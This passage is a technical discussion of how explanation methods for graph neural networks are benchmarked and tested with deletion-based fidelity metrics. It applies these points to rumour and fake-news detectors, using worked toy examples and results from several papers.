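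PGM-Explainer needs no access to the model's internals and no fractional edges, which Vu and Thai say most GNN software does not support. But in a thread made up mostly of retweets with identical text, replacing one retweet's features with the average would change almost nothing, so PGM-Explainer would not mark the retweets as important even if the detector relied on how many there were.

| Explainer | What it varies | What it would return for a propagation graph |
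|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Weights on edges and features | A score for every edge, and one set of features for all nodes |
| PGExplainer | Weights on edges | A score for every edge |
| SubgraphX | Which nodes are present | One connected group of posts or users |
| PGM-Explainer | The features of nodes | A few posts or users, with probabilities linking changes in them to a changed verdict |

### Planting a house

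The best-known test is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues built. They generated a random network of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, and added random edges as noise. The GNN must label each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Ying and colleagues define the correct explanation for a node in a house as that house.

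Other datasets replace the houses with six-node cycles or three-by-three grids attached to a tree. In BA-2motifs, by Luo and colleagues, the GNN classifies whole graphs, as a fake news detector does. The graphs average 25 nodes; half contain a house and the other half contain a five-node cycle.

Luo and colleagues measure an explainer by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random edge inside the motif a higher score than a random edge outside it. A perfect explainer has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beat methods based on gradients and attention by 17.1% on average. PGExplainer beat the leading earlier method by up to 24.7% on graph classification.

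Vu and Thai ran GNNExplainer's public code for their own comparison and got lower scores than Ying and colleagues had published.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, published | GNNExplainer, obtained by Vu and Thai | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.729 | 0.965 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.926 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.862 | 0.954 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.878 |

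On BA-Shapes, PGM-Explainer beats GNNExplainer's published score by 0.04 and the score Vu and Thai obtained for it by 0.236. Vu and Thai suggest that they may not have had the original tuning parameters. The two columns may also report different measures. Ying and colleagues scored how well GNNExplainer ranked the edges, whereas Vu and Thai had each explainer return as many nodes as the motif contains and counted how many were correct. Either way, small differences between published scores on these datasets are weak evidence of which explainer is better.

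### What if the model doesn't use the house?

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) objected that a model may not rely on the planted motif, even though the motif determines the label in the data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their case with an example. If each of two classes has its own motif, a GNN can learn to recognise just one of the motifs and predict the other class by default, using its bias terms (constants added regardless of the input).

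BA-2motifs shows how this could happen. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it. Suppose a GNN always gives "cycle" a score of 1, and gives "house" a score of 2 if it detects the extra edge and 0 otherwise. It would classify every graph correctly. For a graph with a cycle, it would predict "cycle" with a score of 1 against 0 for "house", and its prediction would be the same if we deleted the cycle. The benchmark would give a perfect score to an explainer that highlighted the cycle, and a lower score to a faithful one that found nothing to highlight.

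A fake news detector could easily work like this, checking for signs of a fake and outputting "real" when there are none. An explanation that attributed a "real" verdict to reassuring replies would then be false, even if the replies were sensible.

A model can also rely on only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that on BA-Shapes, for several types of node, a square or a triangle predicts the node's label about as well as the full house. Vu and Thai noticed something similar. When they let PGM-Explainer return fewer nodes than the motif contains, the share of correct nodes rose on three datasets, for example from 0.954 to 0.968 on Tree-Cycles.

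Another of the objections is that a method may find the motif without examining the model at all. Personalised PageRank, for instance, scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to the node in question. It uses only the graph. Amara and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, compared it with several explainers and found that it performed best on the synthetic benchmarks. A test that a method can win without access to the model is poor evidence of faithfulness. (Gradient-based methods did better where the graph structure was complex.)

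An explainer may also fail because the GNN is bad at its task. The GNN that Vu and Thai used for BA-Community, for example, was only 85.4% accurate.

Researchers disagree on the correct explanation for MUTAG, a set of 4,337 real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues say GNNExplainer succeeded when it highlighted a carbon ring together with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues consider highlighting the ring a mistake, because carbon rings are common in both classes.

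These results don't establish that models usually ignore planted motifs, and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some evidence that they often use them. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, explainers that recovered more of the known answer also tended to score higher on a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency, which would be surprising if the GNNs had learned something unrelated to the motifs. The paper concludes that researchers can trust the combined score when they have no known answer. But the test required datasets with a known answer, and the agreement may not hold for messier data.

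### Better benchmarks

Faber and colleagues still recommended synthetic data, and they released three new benchmarks (infection, community and saturation) designed to avoid these problems.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, took up the same objections. Their library, GraphXAI, includes ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs. They designed it so that no trivial method finds the answer, the GNN can learn the task well, and no unlisted pattern explains the label equally well. GraphXAI can also accept several correct answers for one graph. It compares an explanation with each of them and keeps the best score:

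$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{\text{answers}} \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ counts the correct nodes (or edges) in the explanation, $FP$ the wrong ones, and $FN$ the correct ones it missed. If the correct explanation is a five-node house and an explainer returns five nodes, three of them from the house, it scores 3/(3 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.43.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers, including all four described above. On average, SubgraphX did best on the ShapeGGen datasets. Its explanations were 146% more accurate than those of the other methods, but no explainer came first on every measure.

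They also scored unfaithfulness from 0 to 1 by how much the model's output changed when the model received only the highlighted part of the input. The average was 0.75 when the planted motif was a house, and about 60% lower when it was a triangle. Every explanation contained the top 25% of nodes, edges or features, so part of this gap may be because the larger motif did not fit. For node-feature explanations, the best method scored only 0.001 lower than a random choice.

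ShapeGGen makes an accurate GNN more likely to use the planted pattern, but no dataset can guarantee what a particular network learns. Agarwal and colleagues note that a trained GNN may capture only one of several valid reasons, or an entirely different one. Accepting several answers helps a faithful explainer that would otherwise fail, but it can also let an unfaithful one pass. Suppose a molecule contains both NH₂ and NO₂, and the GNN responds only to NO₂. If either group counts as correct, an explanation that highlights NH₂ still receives a perfect score.

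More recent work has moved towards realistic data. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules and tasks where the reason for each label is known, and it also finds limitations in existing explainers. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, still compare their explainer with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but instead of planting motifs, they delete either the highlighted nodes or everything else from molecules and from graphs of the words in short texts.

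### Why the test does not carry over to fake news

Ying and colleagues designed BA-Shapes so that a house-shaped motif determines the labels. No such rule ties a news story's label to particular posts, so there is no known set of posts that a correct explanation should identify. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the correct explanation of a prediction to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which it calls an impossibility. *BAGEL* (2022) adds that even where researchers have collected correct explanations, it is not always clear that the model used them.

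Vu and Thai faced this difficulty with two networks of Bitcoin traders who had rated one another. Their GNN predicted whether an account was trustworthy. They did not know which neighbours it had used, so they adopted a rule of thumb that counted an account in the explanation as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. With three accounts per explanation on one network, PGM-Explainer scored 0.873 and GNNExplainer 0.375. But the GNN had three layers, so accounts up to three steps away could affect its prediction without having rated the target. Negative ratings could affect it too. The rule therefore measures whether an explanation looks sensible, and a faithful explanation could score poorly.

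Ying and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to 2,000 Reddit threads, the closest of their datasets to propagation graphs. Nodes are users, and edges connect users who replied to one another. The GNN distinguished question-and-answer forums from discussion forums. In the question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer's illustrations showed two or three users connected to many others, which Ying and colleagues found sensible because a few experts tend to answer most questions. They had no correct subgraph to compare the illustrations with. In a thread where a few users take part in nearly every exchange, ten edges picked at random would often show the same pattern.

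BA-Shapes does not test much of what an explainer would face in a fake news detector. Its nodes have no features, so only structure can matter, whereas the posts and users in a propagation graph carry text or profile data. The house that the explainer has to find is also compact. If a detector responds to mild scepticism in 60 replies, the correct explanation is large and scattered, and the results of Agarwal and colleagues suggest that explainers perform less well on large explanations.

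Researchers could instead plant a known answer in real threads. For example, they could add a reply containing an invented word to half the threads in the Weibo dataset, use its presence as the label, train Bi-GCN on the result and check which explainers find the reply. This would test the explainers on realistic trees and text, but the model would still be different from the one that detects fake news, and the invented word would be a much simpler clue than most.

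### The direction of a reply

Some GNNs ignore the direction of edges. Researchers often add a reverse edge for every edge before training, which removes the distinction between a post and its reply in a thread. Sun, Li and Dong (2025) argue in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* that this harms explanations.

The best directed subgraph of a given size is provably at least as informative about the labels as the best undirected one, because anyone who has the directed version can work out the undirected one. This theorem concerns information about the labels, not what a trained model uses.

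The experiments compared the usual method with one that preserves edge direction, and reported the results as AUCs. In the new DiLink datasets, direction matters because two random networks are connected by either one-way or two-way edges.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, direction ignored | GNNExplainer, direction kept | PGExplainer, direction ignored | PGExplainer, direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
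| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |

Keeping direction helped a good deal on DiLink and made little difference on the two undirected datasets. (The 0.925 for BA-Shapes is identical to the published score that Vu and Thai could not reproduce.)

The objection by Faber and colleagues applies here too. Sun and colleagues also trained the GNN on the altered graph, so the model changed along with the explanation. A GNN that never receives edge directions cannot use them, so an explanation that omits them may be perfectly faithful to that GNN. The lower AUC shows that the explanation matched the planted answer less well, but the cause could be the model rather than the explainer.

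On five citation and shopping networks, keeping edge direction improved results in 14 of 20 deletion-based comparisons. These results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the usual Fid+ formula for Fid− but still treats lower values as better.

Sun and colleagues did not test reply trees, but the issue clearly arises there. If an explainer gives each reply edge a single weight for both the downward and the upward half of Bi-GCN, a high score could mean that the source post's words mattered once they reached the reply, or that the reply's words mattered once they reached the source. A moderator checking whether the detector used the reply needs to know which. Giving each edge a separate weight for each half would help distinguish the two cases.

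## Deletion tests on rumour detectors

When nobody knows the correct explanation, researchers can still test an explanation by deleting the posts or words it highlights and running the detector again. Such deletion tests are common for molecules and synthetic graphs but rare for fake news. Chin and Lee (2025) ran the most direct one on rumour threads. Their method, CT-LRP, traces a prediction back to individual words, and they counted how often deleting those words changed the prediction.

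### Necessity, sufficiency and sparsity

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by several of SubgraphX's developers, gives the usual formulas. Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $E_i$ its explanation and $G_i \setminus E_i$ the rest of the graph. Let $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ be the probability that the model assigns to $y_i$, the label it predicted for the full graph. Then

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus E_i)_{y_i}\big],$$

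$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(E_i)_{y_i}\big],$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{|E_i|}{|G_i|}\Big).$$

Here $|\cdot|$ counts nodes, edges or features, depending on what the explanation consists of. A high Fid+ indicates necessity, and a low Fid− indicates sufficiency.

A second version uses labels instead of probabilities. Each graph counts as 1 if the verdict changes when the explanation is removed and 0 if it doesn't, so Fid+ is the share of verdicts that change. Some papers use the correct label instead of the predicted one. A change from a wrong verdict to a right one then counts as −1, and Fid+ can't exceed the model's accuracy.

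In the toy thread, S has a feature of 1 and its replies A, B and C have 4, 0 and −1. The full thread's mean is 2.5, and a mean above 1 counts as "fake". The table uses the label version of the scores.

| Explanation | Mean if only the explanation remains | Mean without the explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and A | 5, "fake" | −0.5, "real" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 4, "fake" | 0.33, "real" | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
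| S | 1, "real" | 1, "real" | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0, "real" | 3, "fake" | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The explanation {S, A} gets the best possible score on both tests, but A alone scores equally well with half as many posts. The source post, S, is necessary but not sufficient, so it would score as high as A in a paper that reported only Fid+.

Fid− can also be negative. With the mean in place of a probability, {S, A} has a Fid− of 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, because the model's output is further towards "fake" when it receives only those two posts. Papers treat lower values as better, so −2.5 counts as better than 0, even though an explanation with a score of 0 reproduces the model's output exactly. Negative values also occur with real models. In the survey's tests on tweets, with words as nodes, SubgraphX had a Fid− of about −0.11 at a sparsity of 0.7, meaning the model was more confident with 30% of the graph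 than with all of it.

### Names, signs and random baselines

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same names for the two scores, but *GStarX* (2022) calls them "Fidelity" and "Inv-Fidelity". A different survey, also titled *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, calls them "fidelity" and "inverse fidelity".

Some papers swap Fid+ and Fid−. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) first describes Fid+ as a test of removal, but its formula for Fid+ keeps the explanation and its formula for Fid− removes it. Sun and colleagues also swap them and reverse a sign, defining Fid+ as the probability with only the explanation minus the probability with the full graph. The highest Fid+ they report is 0.989. Under their formula, the model must have given its label a probability of at most 0.011 on the full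 graph, so they probably computed something else.

Sparsity is also defined inconsistently. The survey by SubgraphX's developers describes it in words as the fraction of features that the explanation selects, but its formula gives the fraction left out. *BAGEL* uses entropy, which is zero when an explanation puts all its weight on one node and rises as the weight spreads out, so a shorter explanation has a lower sparsity.

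Even with agreed formulas, scores depend on how much the test deletes. The survey therefore recommends comparing explainers at the same sparsity. The other survey of the same name objects that the same sparsity can affect different graphs very differently. Rumour threads are an extreme case. In the Weibo data, according to *Rumor Detection with Diverse Counterfactual Evidence*, the smallest thread has 10 posts and the largest has 59,318. At a sparsity of 0.9, an explanation of the smallest thread has one post, and an explanation of the largest has about 5,900.

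A test also needs a random baseline. These are some of the survey's results at a sparsity of 0.7 for the tweets and BA-2motifs, a set of synthetic graphs that each contain either a house shape or a cycle.

| Explanation chosen by | Tweets, Fid+ | Tweets, Fid− | BA-2motifs, Fid+ | BA-2motifs, Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.134 | 0.283 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.145 | 0.185 | 0.497 | 0.534 |
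| PGExplainer | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| SubgraphX | 0.284 | −0.109 | 0.864 | 0.069 |

On BA-2motifs, deleting a random 30% of the graph did almost as much damage as deleting the parts GNNExplainer selected, so GNNExplainer's Fid+ of 0.497 is not enough on its own to show success. Distribution shift may be part of the reason, since the model was never trained on graphs with pieces missing. PGExplainer had the worst Fid+ and the best Fid− on the same dataset, so its explanations were nearly sufficient but far from necessary.

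*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) similarly found that, on other graphs, random subgraphs reached fidelity scores comparable to GNNExplainer's. The paper attributes this to the size of the explanations. On the citation network Cora, GNNExplainer's explanations averaged 18 nodes, compared with two for the paper's own method.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

CT-LRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post hoc method that starts from the model's score for one label and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. A unit that contributed more to the next layer receives a larger share. The version known as the epsilon rule is

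$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_k a_k w_{kj}\big)}\; R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The relevances in each layer add up to the output score, apart from the effects of $\epsilon$ and any constants in the model.

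In a GNN, LRP also passes relevance back along the edges. It first divides the toy model's output of 2.5 among the four posts in proportion to their values just before pooling. It then passes each post's relevance back to that post and its neighbours.

| Post | Value before pooling | Relevance | Passed back to S | Passed back to A | Passed back to B | Passed back to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
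| S | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | – | – |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0 | – |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the final scores for S, A, B and C are 0.75, 2, 0 and −0.25. Their exact contributions to the mean are 1, 2, 0 and −0.5. LRP gets S and C wrong because the post's own −1 and the 1 from S cancel out at C. This leaves C with a value of zero, so it receives no relevance to pass back, and both contributions are lost. The scores still add up to 2.5, so a correct total does not prove that LRP has divided the score correctly, even in a model this simple. Its results need testing like those of any other explainer.

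### From posts to words

*RumourGraphXplainer* (Chin, Lim and Lee, 2024) had already applied LRP to Bi-GCN and to EBGCN, a successor that learns how much weight to give some edges. The results show a problem with scoring posts for one label at a time.

For each thread, they computed every post's relevance to each of four labels (non-rumour, false, true and unverified) and took the most relevant quarter of posts for each label. They then compared these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of posts in both sets divided by the number in either. The comparison covered only threads with at least 20 posts, which left 1,799 from PHEME.

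On PHEME, the top posts for "false" and for "true" had an average similarity of 0.93 in the half of Bi-GCN that passes information down the tree, and 0.98 in the other half. A moderator who asked why the detector called a rumour false rather than true would see almost the same posts highlighted for either label. The top posts for "false" and "non-rumour" had a similarity of 0.18 in the downward half, compared with about 0.14 for two random quarters of a large thread.

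One way to address this is to compare the evidence for one label with the evidence for the others, as contrastive excitation backpropagation does. This method also traces a score backwards, and in the same half of Bi-GCN it lowered the similarity between "false" and "true" from 0.93 to 0.60.

CT-LRP makes a similar comparison, but with words. It continues the backward pass from each post to the words in it, so each word gets its own relevance score. It then drops any word that is more relevant to another label than to the one being explained. Suppose "hospital" has a relevance of 0.30 to "false" and 0.35 to "true", while "hoax" has 0.25 and 0.05. In an explanation of "false", plain LRP would rank "hospital" first, but CT-LRP would drop it and keep "hoax".

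An explanation that highlights individual words leaves the reader less to guess than one that highlights a whole post. A reply may contain a denial, a joke and a footballer's name, and the detector may have responded only to the name.

### How often the verdict changed

Chin and Lee tested CT-LRP on Bi-GCN, EBGCN and ClaHi-GAT (the claim-guided graph attention network), using threads from Twitter, Weibo and PHEME. They compared it with plain LRP, contrastive excitation backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which resembles CAM but uses gradients instead of the classifier's weights.

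Deleting the words that CT-LRP highlighted changed the prediction in 11% to 67% of cases, depending on the detector and dataset. Deleting what the node-level methods highlighted changed it in at most 12%. Deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness than a word cloud or a reader's rating because they measure how the detector responds. The results show that at least some of these detectors depend heavily on words that CT-LRP can find.

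The range is wide, though. At the lower end, 89% of the verdicts stayed the same without the words that supposedly explained them. The figures also measure only whether the highlighted words were necessary, not whether the detector would have reached the same verdict from those words alone.

Contrasting labels does not always improve the explanations. On Twitter with Bi-GCN, plain word-level scoring did better than CT-LRP (0.526 against 0.488). Much of CT-LRP's advantage over the node-level methods may therefore come from scoring words rather than from contrasting labels.

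Word-level and node-level explanations are inherently hard to compare because a word-level method has many more possible deletions to choose from. Deleting a post's text means deleting all its words, so a word-level method can make every deletion to the text that a node-level method can, as well as many others. If every post in a 20-post thread contains the word "hoax", for example, a node-level explanation that deletes two posts leaves the word in the other 18, but a word-level explanation can delete it everywhere and leave the rest of the text alone. A low score for the node-level methods could mean that whole posts are the wrong unit for these detectors, even if the methods ranked the posts correctly.

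The two kinds of explanation also need a common measure of size. The paper uses sparsity, but its scores don't seem to match the definition in its text. The difference affects the results because Chin and Lee multiply sparsity by the change in predictions to get a combined score. *GStarX* uses the same kind of product and defines sparsity as the share of the graph left out. In the toy thread, this gives 0.75 for A and 0.5 for {S, A}, so the shorter explanation ranks higher. If sparsity meant the share kept, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the longer one would rank higher.

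The paper's combined score for EBGCN on Weibo also doesn't match its parts. The paper prints 0.083, but the two factors, 0.461 and 0.497, multiply to 0.229. Multiplying the factors for each thread before averaging could produce this gap if verdicts changed mainly in threads with long explanations, but a misprint seems more likely because the mismatch is isolated.

The results on PHEME have a more basic weakness, which is that the detectors' accuracy was only about 0.42 with the pooling step that Chin and Lee used. In the nine-event version of PHEME, 63% of the threads are non-rumours, so a model that always answered "non-rumour" would do much better. Even among the rumours alone, always answering "true" would be right 44% of the time. An explanation can still be faithful to an inaccurate detector, but such a detector may give its top two labels nearly equal scores on many threads, and then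 a small deletion can change its answer whether or not the deleted words were important. To interpret how often deletions change the answer on PHEME, one would want to know how often deleting the same number of random words also changes it.

### Why deleting whole posts might change so little

A rate of 12% or less, and often close to zero, may mean that the node-level explainers picked the wrong posts. One could check this on small threads by trying every possible deletion. A thread of 20 posts has only 190 pairs. If deleting one of them changes the verdict and deleting the explainer's pair does not, the explainer picked the wrong posts.

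The posts may instead be redundant. If the toy thread had a fourth reply, D, identical to A, the mean would be 3.8. Deleting either A or D would lower it to 2.5, which is still "fake". Deleting both would lower it to 0.33 and change the verdict. A and D would therefore each have a Fid+ of 0, although the verdict depends on the pair. Either one would pass a sufficiency test, because a thread with only A or only D has a mean of 4.

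Redundancy is plausible in real threads. Threads in the Weibo data average 816 posts, and many replies to a dubious story express the same doubt. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (2025) questions the common assumption that rumours form deep reply trees. In a shallow tree, most replies answer the source post directly and occupy the same position in the graph, so one can more easily replace another. If redundancy explains the deletion results, the node-level explanations were too short, though not exactly wrong.

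A third possibility is that the verdict rests on the source post. The deletion test would miss this only if the source post stayed in the graph, either because the test never deletes it or because the explainer ranks it too low. An explainer could easily rank it too low in Bi-GCN, which attaches the source post's features to every other post. In *RumourGraphXplainer*, Chin and colleagues treat the copies of those features that enter the second layer as constants when they score the text. Relevance that flows through those copies never reaches the source post, so the post could receive too little credit. If an explainer did the same, the test could delete replies and leave in place the text that decided the verdict.

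The word-level results fit this account, since CT-LRP can highlight words in both the source post and the replies. They fit the redundancy explanation equally well, because one can delete a repeated word from every reply. Deleting the highlighted words from only the source post in one test, and from only the replies in another, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Which of these accounts is correct matters to moderators. If a detector relies on the source post, a moderator should ignore the highlighted replies. If it relies on 60 replies that all express the same doubt, the moderator should see a summary of them rather than the top three.

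### Other tests on fake news graphs

Other deletion tests on fake news graphs are hard to find. DCE-RD, the detector from *Rumor Detection with Diverse Counterfactual Evidence*, comes close because its training involves deletion. For each thread it uses attention scores to sample several connected subgraphs, typically between two and six. One part of the training objective rewards the model for predicting the correct label from these subgraphs. Another part,

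$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(\bar{y} \mid G \setminus s),$$

rewards it for predicting the opposite label, $\bar{y}$, when a subgraph $s$ is missing from the thread $G$. (This is the objective in simplified form, for a single subgraph.)

The paper reports an accuracy of 0.933 on Weibo and 0.903 on MC-Fake, a collection of Twitter threads about politics, health and other news. It aims for explanations that are necessary to the verdict, but does not show that they are, because it does not report how often deleting a subgraph changed the verdict on threads that the model had not trained on.

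A high rate of changed verdicts would also be hard to interpret. DCE-RD always keeps the source post when it deletes a subgraph from the thread. Even if the source post alone is enough to show that a rumour is false, the model can satisfy the training objective by learning to reverse its verdict whenever the most prominent replies are missing. Deleting those replies would then change the verdict every time, but only because the model was trained to react to their absence. The same result would be much better evidence that the verdict depended on the replies if the detector had been trained without this objective.

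*RumourGraphXplainer* includes a test that deletes edges but keeps all the text. Chin and colleagues compared which posts ranked in the top quarter before and after the deletion. The top posts stayed much the same in the half of Bi-GCN that works down the tree, but changed in the other half. Chin and colleagues count this among their evidence that the detectors rely more on text than on structure, though control experiments on the detectors can test that claim more directly. The deletion test is an indirect test of explanations, because either the ranking or the verdict can change without the other.

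They also scored each edge individually. The printed formula adds up the weights that the model uses to pass messages along the edge and along the edges that follow it. Bi-GCN doesn't learn those weights, and the formula doesn't depend on the label. Yet the reported edge rankings differ between labels, so the scores must include something that the formula leaves out.

CT-LRP does not score edges. If a detector's verdict depended on who answered whom, CT-LRP could still return a list of words, and a moderator could not tell from the list that the thread's structure had mattered. Testing an explanation of structure would mean deleting the highlighted reply links, keeping every post, and recording whether the verdict changed.

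## What deletion does to a graph, and attempts to repair the test

If deleting part of a thread changes a detector's output, that part may have mattered. But the output can also change just because the damaged thread is unlike anything in the training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. They have proposed several repairs to the test, each of which makes its own assumption.

The tester also has to decide what counts as removing something. In the toy thread, S, A, B and C have features of 1, 4, 0 and −1, and a mean above 1 counts as "fake". We can remove A in at least three ways.

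| What we remove | S | A | B | C | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | Fake |
| The edge between S and A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | Fake |
| A's feature (set to zero) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Real |
| A itself | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Real |

Only deleting the node leaves the thread as it would be if nobody had written the reply. A is necessary to the verdict under two of these tests, but not under the one that cuts only the edge.

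Zero is a harmless value here because reply B has it too. But in UPFD, an account's features are averages of numbers from a language model, so a row of zeros is unlikely to resemble any real account.

### When the remainder looks strange

Every reply tree in a rumour dataset is connected, since each post leads back to the source. Deleting a reply in the middle disconnects everything below it. Sufficiency tests change the graph more. The smallest thread in the Weibo data has 10 posts, so a test that keeps 10% of a 60-post thread gives the detector only six, and training did not determine what it should output for a thread that small.

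Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show this happening with molecules in *GInX-Eval*. When they gave a trained GNN only the fragments that make certain molecules toxic, it classified the fragments as non-toxic, so a correct explanation would fail the sufficiency test.

Necessity tests can err in the opposite direction, counting irrelevant edges as necessary because deleting them lowers accuracy. Amara and colleagues built graphs that each contain a house or a grid attached to a random network, and they deleted edges from least to most important, starting with those outside the house or grid. Accuracy should have held until the deletions reached the house or grid, which determines the label, but it fell before then.

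They attribute the fall to distribution shift. It could also have happened because the original model relied on some edges outside the pattern, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two causes. All the repairs share this difficulty, because they measure the model's reaction to a strange graph, which is information about the model but not what a moderator wants to know.

### Deleting only a little

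Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, keep the damaged graph close to the original. They define

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(\Psi)\big)_y\big],$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f\big(\Psi \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus \Psi)\big)_y\big].$$

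Here $\Psi$ is the explanation, $f(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of label $y$, and $E_\alpha$ picks each edge with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the usual Fid+ and Fid−. Zheng and colleagues set them to 0.1 and 0.9 and used 50 random samples. In a thread with 100 reply links, 20 of them in the explanation, their Fid+ deletes about two of those 20 at a time instead of all of them. Their Fid− keeps all 20 and deletes about eight of the other links.

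The scores were tested by gradually degrading the planted pattern in each of four datasets, dropping some correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good Fid+ should fall as the explanation's distance from the planted pattern grows, which would give a rank correlation of −1 between the two.

| Dataset | GCN, usual Fid+ | GCN, partial deletion | GIN, usual Fid+ | GIN, partial deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
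| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

GCN and GIN (Graph Isomorphism Network) are two common types of GNN. In four of the eight cases, the usual Fid+ tended to be higher for worse explanations. Partial deletion put nearly all of them in the right order, except with GIN on Tree-Grid, where both scores exactly reversed the order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. GIN may also not use the grids at all, in which case explanations should not be judged by their closeness to the planted answer.

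The repair assumes that deleting a small part of an explanation shows what deleting all of it would do. Suppose 20 replies express the same doubt and any five of them are enough for the verdict. Deleting about two will almost never change the verdict, so the explanation will look unnecessary. The repair doesn't help when an explanation has a single edge. That edge is either kept or deleted, so the new Fid+ is exactly a tenth of the usual one and still includes the effect of distribution shift. The formulas also delete only edges, so the text of every reply stays in the thread.

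### Training the model to expect gaps

Some models go wrong even after a light deletion. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, masked a random 10% of the pixels in a set of small photographs, and the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. They then trained a copy of the classifier further on randomly masked images, using the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(X - P_\beta \odot X),\ Y\big)\big],$$

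where $P_\beta$ is a random mask that covers at most a share $\beta$ of the input $X$, $Y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss. The copy kept an accuracy of 73.0% with 10% of the pixels missing.

The test then uses the copy and never removes more than it has learned to cope with. For an input of $n$ parts and an explanation of $s$ parts, it removes a random share

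$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

of the explanation. Take a thread of 100 posts with 40 in the explanation. With the paper's settings of 0.5 for $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the test removes 10 posts at a time instead of 20.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and checking whether the score ranked the resulting versions by how noisy they were. On the same photographs, with explanations from Grad-CAM, the correlation for Fid+ was 0.81 with ordinary deletion, 0.20 with partial deletion and −0.60 with the fine-tuned copy. The ideal is again −1, so the fine-tuned copy improved the ranking but did not fully correct it.

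They did not test it on graphs, but their results on text matter for rumour detectors. A sentiment classifier lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when they masked 10% of the words, and ordinary deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly. They recommend first measuring accuracy under random masking, then using ordinary deletion if accuracy stays high. Anyone with a trained Bi-GCN could run that check in an afternoon.

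Fine-tuning makes the copy a different model, and its predictions agree less often with the original's as $\beta$ rises. Zheng and colleagues argue that the important features survive, on the grounds that heat maps of the two models look alike, but these tests were supposed to replace that sort of visual evidence.

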